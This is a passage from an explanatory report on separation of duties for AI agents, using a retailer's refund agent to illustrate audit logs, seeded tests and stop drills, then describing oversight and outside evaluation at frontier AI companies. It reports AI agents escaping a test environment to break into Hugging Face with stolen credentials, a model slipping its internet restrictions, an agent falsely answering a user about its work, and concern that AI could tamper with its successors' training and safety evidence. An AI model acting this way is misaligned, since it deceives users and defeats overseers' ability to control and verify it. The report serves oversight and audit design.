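| Who approved it? | The rule, AI reviewer or clerk that decided, the decision, the time and what the screen showed | The approval software |
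| Who executed it? | The payment's identifying number, the approval it relied on and the amount that left the account | The payment software |
| Who checked it? | The checker's name, the evidence consulted, the finding and any correction | The audit software |

Rhodes and Kang specify 18 fields for each event, including one that links every action to the decision that allowed it, so a payment without an approval is easy to spot. Their log also records refusals, and their validator rejects any history in which a refused action is followed by a change that depends on it.

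The record should also keep the evidence as it was when the agent acted. If the courier's website showed a parcel as delivered on Monday and lost on Friday, an auditor who looks on Friday will think the agent paid for no reason. Rhodes and Kang store such external responses with the event. In their prototype, a standard history of eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes. At that size, a year of the retailer's refunds would take up about 1.6 gigabytes.

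The agent's own case note is weak evidence of what it did, because it repeats any misreading that led to the payment. The note may also be false. Help Net Security reports that one of the two OpenAI agents gave an untrue answer when a user asked it directly about its work. An auditor doesn't need to settle whether a false note is a lie or an error, because the payment provider's statement independently shows what left the account.

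Rhodes and Kang therefore give record-keeping to a separate recorder, which also assigns each event its official time and sequence number. Customers need to keep their own records because suppliers' alerts are no substitute. OpenAI's customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the reason attached to an alert describes a category of concern and is not a transcript, and that it may be blank.

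### Append-only logs

Software can add entries to an append-only log but cannot change or delete them. Access permissions enforce this, and a hash chain shows whether someone got around them. Each entry receives a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint:

**hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)**

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If someone changes a $180 refund in entry 500 to $80, the entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one that went into entry 501.

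A person with full control of the log could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 500 onwards, or cut off the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. The retailer can make both detectable by sending the latest fingerprint every hour to someone outside the refund team, such as its external accountants. Changes to entries less than an hour old could still go undetected, so the recorder should also sign each entry with a key that nobody on the team holds.

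An intact chain of log entries doesn't show whether any events were left out. Rhodes and Kang's guarantees depend on the recorder sealing an entry before the action takes effect. To support this assumption, they give a single component the only credentials that can make changes. At the retailer, only the payment software would hold the key to the payment provider, and it would wait for the log to confirm each entry before sending money, so a log failure would delay refunds. The finance department could then compare the log with the provider's statement every day and investigate any payment without an entry.

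### When the log loses entries

Logs can also lose entries by accident. In Jing's tests, the log captured every adjudication, execution, receipt and close-out when actions ran one at a time, but it lost between 10% and 31% of its entries without warning when several processes wrote to it at once.

If each refund needs four entries and the losses fall at random, few refunds keep a complete history:

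| Processes writing at once | Entries lost | Refunds that keep all four entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 67% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 37% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 22% |

The last column is a calculation, not part of Jing's measurements, but it shows why even a 10% loss is serious. An auditor who finds a payment without a logged approval cannot tell whether nobody approved it or the approval is missing from the log. If hundreds of refunds a day lack a logged approval, a payment that nobody approved will not attract attention.

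Jing's repair made each process lock the file, write its entry in one operation and wait until the entry was on the disk. The log then lost no entries in five runs with each number of writers (one, two, four and eight). Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which hardly matters for a refund. Twelve lines in the original log were also damaged, and the software that read it skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them.

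A log also takes longer to search as it grows. With four entries per refund, the retailer would add 16,000 lines a day and pass 50,000 on the fourth day. At 50,000 lines, Jing's software took 676 milliseconds to find the oldest record and 164 to find the newest. A better search method cut these times to 228 milliseconds and under one millisecond. The retailer should index its log before launch, because a team with impatient customers may be tempted to switch off a check that delays every refund.

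### What internal audit does

The Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model sets out who should run controls and who should test them. The first line delivers the service and manages its risks. At the retailer, this is the head of customer service, the refund team and the clerks. The second line, which includes the validator and the permissions team, provides expertise and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, gives the board an independent opinion on whether the other arrangements work.

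Internal audit therefore tests controls but does not operate them. If an auditor approved large refunds, nobody independent would be left to check whether those approvals were sound. The institute's standards presume that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for within the past year, so a validator who moves to internal audit should not audit the refund agent right away.

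In many companies the head of internal audit reports to the finance director on budgets and staff. That is awkward here because the finance director is the consequence owner and can halt payments. For this work, the auditors should report to the board, which should also protect their budget. They should read the log itself, because the refund team may have chosen what its dashboard shows.

BDO agrees that internal audit should not own the separation of duties, and gives it the job of explaining conflicts in terms of what could go wrong. A board should worry if it is told that "one engineer can raise the refund limit and silence the alarm", but is unlikely to if it is told only that "User 4417 holds roles R12 and R31".

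### Planting bad refunds

A seeded test places known bad cases in a live workflow and measures how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic ran such a test in its Claude Code study by planting commands. The retailer's validator could run one every quarter, and internal audit could repeat it once a year with its own cases.

1. The validator decides in advance what counts as a catch. Refusing the refund counts, and so does asking for the evidence that would expose it.
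2. The validator builds 60 bad refunds by altering copies of past cases. Some repeat errors that reviewers have missed before, and others use tricks that no customer has yet tried.
3. Someone outside the refund team gives the payment software the planted order numbers, so that it will not send money even if a reviewer approves. The reviewers and the agent cannot see this list.
4. The validator adds about five planted cases a day to the clerks' usual 400, at random times that include the last hour of a shift.
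5. Some valid refunds that look suspicious go in as well. Without them, a clerk who refused everything would get a perfect score.
6. After 12 days the validator counts the catches, shows the reviewers what they missed and removes the planted cases from the refund statistics.

The clerks should know that the retailer plants cases, but not which cases they are. Knowing may keep them more alert, and if the retailer kept the practice secret, it would feel like a trap when they found out. Past failures are a good source of cases. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in its models, and found that improving the results on those tests led to safer behaviour in deployment.

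If the reviewers catch 54 of the 60 bad refunds, their catch rate is 90%. A sample of 60 is small, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson interval, which Jing also uses for small samples, estimates the range:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

With p = 0.9, n = 60 and z = 1.96, this gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. If 60 bad refunds reach the clerks on a normal day, they probably let 3 to 12 of them through.

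| Planted cases caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 54 of 60 | 90% | 80% to 95% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 540 of 600 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

The retailer should not draw strong conclusions from small changes between quarters. A fall from 54 catches to 48 could be due to chance, although it would justify another test.

The overall rate also depends on which cases the validator planted. Suppose 40 of the 60 were simple duplicates and 20 had forged courier receipts, and the clerks caught all the duplicates but only 14 of the forgeries. Their overall catch rate would still be 90%, but their catch rate for forgeries, which a thief would use, would be 70%, with an interval of 48% to 85%.

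A seeded test cannot include errors that nobody has imagined, so the retailer also needs to recheck a random sample of the refunds that its rules and AI reviewer passed. OpenAI similarly sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen for further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. For the retailer, rechecking 5% of 3,600 refunds a day means 180 refunds, or nine hours of a clerk's time. If 20 of the 3,600 are bad, the sample will contain about one of them each day.

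### Testing the stop

A stop that has never been used may not work. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model reached an external chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. People were then unsure whether it should have stopped, and shutting it down by hand took about two and a half hours. In that time, the refund agent would pay about 417 refunds, totaling $25,000.

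A month earlier, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) had described a rule that might have prevented the confusion. When an alert indicated a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected its teams to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Whether or not that rule covered the September run, people need to practise a procedure before they can follow it under pressure.

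OpenAI has since built Control Room, which prevents further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. According to Raj, it works where the models generate their output and doesn't rely on each workload's code. If Control Room fails, the system denies all requests. The design is sensible, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system has decided to stop the job. OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or said how often it has used it.

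The retailer can test its own stop control at a quiet hour. The finance director gives the command from an ordinary login, without help from an engineer, while an auditor notes the time. The auditor then counts any payments made after that time in the payment provider's records, because a confirmation message may not show that payments have stopped. In OpenAI's customer guide, for example, a "paused" flag confirms that the system registered a block, but not that the work stopped or that earlier actions were reversed.

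The drill should also check that the agent's helpers cannot make payments and that the agent cannot restart itself. In a separate drill, an engineer switches off the service that checks the limits, which should also stop payments. A ten-minute drill delays about 28 refunds.

### Testing self-approval and expired access

Software can still allow self-approval after the permissions team writes a rule against it. The tester therefore has to attempt self-approval, using test accounts and an order that cannot pay out.

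| The tester tries to | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Approve a $250 refund from the account that prepared it | The software refuses |
| Have one copy of the agent approve another copy's proposal | The software refuses, because both work under one mandate |
| Use the same approval for a second payment | The software refuses |
| Pay with a credential from a mandate that ended yesterday | The software refuses and alerts the permissions team |
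| Open the refund screen as a clerk who changed departments last week | The software refuses |
| Pay a valid refund with a valid approval | The software would pay |

The valid refund belongs in the table because a broken control can look like a strict one. One of the faults Jing found made some kinds of request fail every time. The software treated the error as a refusal, so it appeared safer even though part of it did not work.

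Another fault let an agent reuse an approval, but it did not appear in the ordinary results. Jing found it only by presenting a used approval again. An early version blocked 77.8% of such attempts, and making each approval valid only once raised this to 100%.

Tests can also cause damage or give misleading results. During one of Jing's experiments, two test commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A check after each case detected the loss, and Jing restored the file. In another experiment, a deliberately introduced fault silently stopped taking effect after a software change, which distorted the result. The tester should therefore confirm that each test did what it was supposed to do and have a way to undo its effects.

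### Signs that separation exists only on paper

Between tests, the log can show when people have stopped doing the work the policy describes. Most of the signs also have an innocent explanation, so they are reasons to investigate further.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks approve within seconds | The cases are easy | Plant a bad refund that only the warehouse log would expose |
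| Reviewers reject almost nothing | The agent is rarely wrong | Compare the rejections with the error rate in a random sample |
| The same two people always approve each other's requests | The team is small | Change the pairs and see whether rejections rise |
| Alerts go only to the refund team | They know the system best | Ask who outside the team read the last ten |
| Several people or agents share a login | Separate accounts cost money | Count the logins, then separate them anyway |
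| An exception has no end date | The rules do not cover a real need | Ask who accepted the risk, and when they last reconsidered it |

Shared logins are the least acceptable weakness, because every other check depends on knowing who acted. Exceptions to separation of duties require more judgement. BDO accepts that full separation is not always practical, and asks whether the organisation understands a conflict, has consciously accepted it and has other controls to reduce the risk. For example, an engineer might receive permission to change the alarm during a busy weekend in January and still have it in June, even though somebody accepted the risk only for that weekend.

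BDO also notes that role changes, reorganisations, system updates and temporary access can create conflicts in the months between annual reviews. The permissions team can check for conflicts whenever one of these changes happens. When a clerk transfers to another department, for example, the team should check the clerk's permissions against the conflict matrix that day.

### What the checks cost

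Help Net Security reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. It also reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that safety cases and stricter evidence requirements slow its releases. Published figures for the losses these controls prevent are much harder to find, so an organisation has to make its own estimate.

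For the retailer, assume that staff cost $30 an hour and an average bad refund is $100.

| Cost | Basis | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide 400 cases | 20 hours | $600 |
| Clerks recheck 180 random refunds | 9 hours | $270 |
| Reviewers refuse 40 valid refunds | $15 each in appeals and lost goodwill | $600 |
| Customers wait for a decision | 40 extra calls at $5 each | $200 |
| Seeded tests and drills | 30 hours a quarter | $10 |
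| **Total** | | **$1,680** |

If the clerks stop 54 bad refunds a day, they save $5,400. Across the interval from the seeded test, the savings range from about $4,800 to $5,700, so the checks are worth their cost. The checks break even at about 17 bad refunds a day. If the agent improved until only ten bad refunds a day reached the clerks, the retailer should send them fewer cases.

Even then, it should keep the cumulative limits, the log and the stop, because they protect against rare, large errors. In the delivery-charge example, a daily cap that stayed in force until someone found the cause would have reduced the loss from $2.4 million to $70,000. Even if such an error happened only once in ten years, the cap would save an average of about $640 a day.

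The estimate leaves out what the customers lose. The reviewers refuse 40 people with valid claims a day. If a quarter of them never appeal, and each was owed $60, they lose $600 a day in total and the retailer keeps the money. The finance director has to count this as a harm, because otherwise the cheapest way to improve the figures will be to refuse more people.

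## How AI companies divide these duties internally

The retailer can at least appoint a validator with no connection to the company that built the underlying model. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also use them as agents in their own research, so one company may be the agent's developer, user and tester.

If an AI agent helps write the training code for a company's next model and also helps run that model's safety tests, a flaw in the agent could damage both the new model and the evidence about it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, describes how AI systems that an AI company relies on heavily could manipulate how it trains their successors and the evidence it uses to judge their safety. The policy adds that AI might eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk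 assessment, and that reviewers would then have to consider whether an AI had tampered with it.

The four duties still apply inside AI companies. One person has to decide whether a new model may do work inside the company, and another has to decide whether it can access the training code or the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A validator has to test the model, and a consequence owner has to assess the combined effect of thousands of its actions.

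### Who tests, reviews and decides

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the review to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions, which the board can reverse. The framework also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

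This resembles NIST's procedure, except that the assessors here work for the people who decide. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the group's leadership rotates every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A chair nearing the end of a term may also hope for a good job from the leaders whose plans the group reviews.

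These decision rights may soon change. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

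Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the company believes the benefits justify it. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision on release. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed the reports' sections on automated research and on misaligned AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

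Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) describes a review the company conducts before releasing a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that are advanced at AI research. An internal governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate. In a pilot with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, METR assessed the risk from agents the companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning.

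| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the safety tests? | Several internal teams | Internal teams | Internal teams |
| Who reviews the results? | Safety Advisory Group, and METR on some projects | METR and SecureBio, for parts of the Risk Reports | An internal governance body, and METR in the 2026 pilot |
| Who decides on release? | Company leadership | Company leadership | The internal governance body |
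| Who decides on internal use? | Company leadership | Company leadership | The same body, for large-scale use of models advanced at AI research |
| Who can overrule the decision? | The board | The board | Not disclosed |
| What do outside reviewers earn? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In all three companies, the people who decide on release are also responsible for commercial success. As with the retailer's head of customer service, the protection therefore has to come from whoever reports on the evidence.

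Controlling access to models is a separate duty. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to require several people to authorise access to model weights, and to make that access temporary and as narrow as possible (Anthropic, 2026). Its current policy recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger controls once AI can automate AI research. These would stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on how staff may use the models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

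Nobody holds the fourth duty for the industry as a whole. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3, from February 2026. It argues that if one careful company paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

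That argument is reasonable, but every competitor can make it too. Each company may keep to its own framework while the combined risk grows, much as the refund agent kept every payment under $200. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

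Anthropic has given people without a financial stake in the company some power over its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026).

Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It can approve or refuse the reviewers Anthropic selects, and the company must brief it regularly. Its power to refuse reviewers is the most useful of these for independent verification, because executives could otherwise choose a friendly reviewer alone.

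But these powers concern information and reviewers, not releases. To stop a model, the Trust would apparently have to persuade or replace the directors, and the model could be released before it managed to do so. The retailer would have the same problem if its finance director could help choose the next head of customer service but could not stop a payment. The trustees also depend on briefings from the company unless they ask for an outside review.

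The Trust has little formal power outside board elections. Fortune reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The Trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended, so its strength depends partly on who can change them. Since Anthropic is going public, investors with a lot of money at stake may also care who can do so.

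### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was the main technical contact for the investigators. By early October, OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

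OpenAI said an internal investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him only orally, without giving details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

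The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that during METR's inquiry, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to make sure outsiders could not view the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR read the logs, of passing on the information.

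Greenblatt denies being the source. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a monitoring proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He and Korbak say OpenAI cited their use of disappearing messages on the app Signal, which Korbak describes as ordinary security practice. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this, and that Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

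Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. If Wang is right about her request, an ordinary review of unused permissions would have prevented the incident.

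The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have findings about its former employees that it cannot publish, and any company can dismiss someone who leaks its secrets. Still, nobody disputes that OpenAI was the subject of METR's inquiry, employed the investigators' main contact, ran the investigation into his conduct and then fired him. A safety researcher inside the company may understand its systems better than any outsider, but the company decides what that researcher works on and whether they keep their job.

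This weakens the check even if OpenAI had good reasons. Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but fear would be a natural response to an unexplained dismissal. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes former OpenAI employee Girish Sastry, who accuses the company of giving vague explanations and counting on people to forget the story. The post also quotes OpenAI as saying it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations in the researchers' letter to its board, which included keeping outside auditors inside the company.

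The letter also asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules on which channels employees may use and what information they may share would give employees something to follow and let the company point to a breach. OpenAI could also require the board's safety committee to approve the dismissal of anyone assigned to help an outside investigation. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but a disagreement about how much METR should see might not count as reporting a violation.

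### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator does not fear dismissal in the same way, but still needs the company's permission to enter. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes how METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

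OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced what they wrote and redacted. Their account is evidence that a company can affect an evaluator's report without exercising a veto.

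The companies want some control over evaluators because evaluators may carry secrets to a competitor. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as of 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

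Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

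Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, and only METR has reached the highest. At the lowest level, where SecureBio works, an evaluator conducts a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, the internal design of a model. Excluding architecture could matter a great deal, because the dispute at OpenAI was partly about designs that let a model reason without writing its thoughts down, which would remove evidence that monitors rely on. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic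 therefore decides when its evaluator needs those details.

Fears about leaks have some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic's arrangement keeps the six evaluators' work from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Reuters reports that two further measures are under discussion. Company staff would watch embedded evaluators as they work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. Staff observers would protect secrets, but they could also discourage employees from speaking frankly. METR has asked for private interviews with staff.

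An employee of METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood published results from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies employ capable security teams, so these results support the case for technical independence, though they do not show how many vulnerabilities the evaluators missed.

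Evaluators can also show how a company's comments changed their work. METR (2026) published its original review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and a version updated in anticipation of changes to the report, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can see what changed and judge whether the evaluator gave way or the company improved its argument.

Much less is public about how evaluators are paid. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If that money comes from outside the AI companies, METR can keep operating if one of them withdraws access. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and a consultancy may hope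 to sell other services to a company it evaluates.

The three tests of independence from IEEE 1012 give different results for each arrangement:

| Who checks | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Weak, since its members are company leaders | Weak, since leadership can reject its advice | None |
| Google DeepMind's governance body | Weak, since it is internal | Not disclosed | None |
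| METR inside Anthropic | Strong, apart from limits on architecture | Fairly strong, but Anthropic controls entry | No equity, payment not disclosed |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Strong within a narrow scope | Weak, since it needs approval to publish | No equity, payment not disclosed |

### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising the US government that they would bring in outside checkers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes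 the problems.

The accord covers validation more than the other duties. The board committee could act as consequence owner if it sees figures on combined risk and has the power to stop a model. The accord does not specify who should authorise an agent for internal use or who should approve its access to code and weights.

On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

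| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are to monitor models' alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face break-in.

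The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. It also sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined any logs. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common or government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord also leaves each company to negotiate its auditors' access, fees and right to publish.

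Another difficulty is that the companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor may therefore help to write the standards and then test the company against them. The board committee could avoid this by having someone else approve the standards or by appointing a different auditor to do the testing.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require outside checks. In September 2026 he said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. The legislation would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger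 model could help build the next one.

Waiting before using a new model for research would give validators time to work before the model can influence its successor's training and tests. Anthropic has begun a small experiment of this kind, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Fourteen days is enough to run many automated tests, but METR's exercises on the companies' monitoring systems each took three weeks.

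David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to the disadvantage of smaller competitors. The concern has some basis, since Anthropic can easily find desks and computers for six evaluators, but the same requirement could seriously burden a company of 30 people. If the largest companies help write the standards, they may also choose tests that suit their own models.

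In its policy, Anthropic suggests sparing smaller developers from unnecessary work, and a law could do this by applying only to the most capable models. The power to block training would also mainly affect the largest companies, including Anthropic. The objection seems at least as strong against the voluntary accord, under which companies choose their own auditors and meet to set the standards. A law could reduce the industry's control by having someone else choose the auditors and set the standards, provided the companies did not write the law.

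Company-paid auditors have a good practical case. A company can hire one next week without waiting for Congress, and the public doesn't have to pay. The company can also offer access that a government agency might spend years negotiating. METR's best access so far came from voluntary agreements, which produced findings the companies could use. Refusing all company-paid audits until a perfectly independent system existed would leave the companies checking themselves.

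The objection is that an auditor who wants to return next year has a reason to be lenient. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's admission about their Hugging Face report supports this, since they were worried about future access. A fee would add to the pressure, but some pressure would remain without one as long as the company decided who gets access.

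Taking the choice of auditor away from the company therefore seems more important than finding another source of money. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors, set the minimum access and decide disputes over redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Both arrangements give outsiders desks and internal access, but a bank does not choose its examiners. Until a public body exists to assign auditors, a company could let independent directors appoint the auditor for several years and require their consent for an early dismissal. Anthropic's Trust already has part of this power.

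More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter that asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Those conditions would help any auditor, whoever pays, but they would not create more auditors, and few organisations currently have the skills to do this work. METR has assessed agents or monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could leave the same problem undetected at all four. Limiting each evaluator to one company at a time would reduce that risk if there were enough good evaluators, but with so few, it might leave some companies without one.
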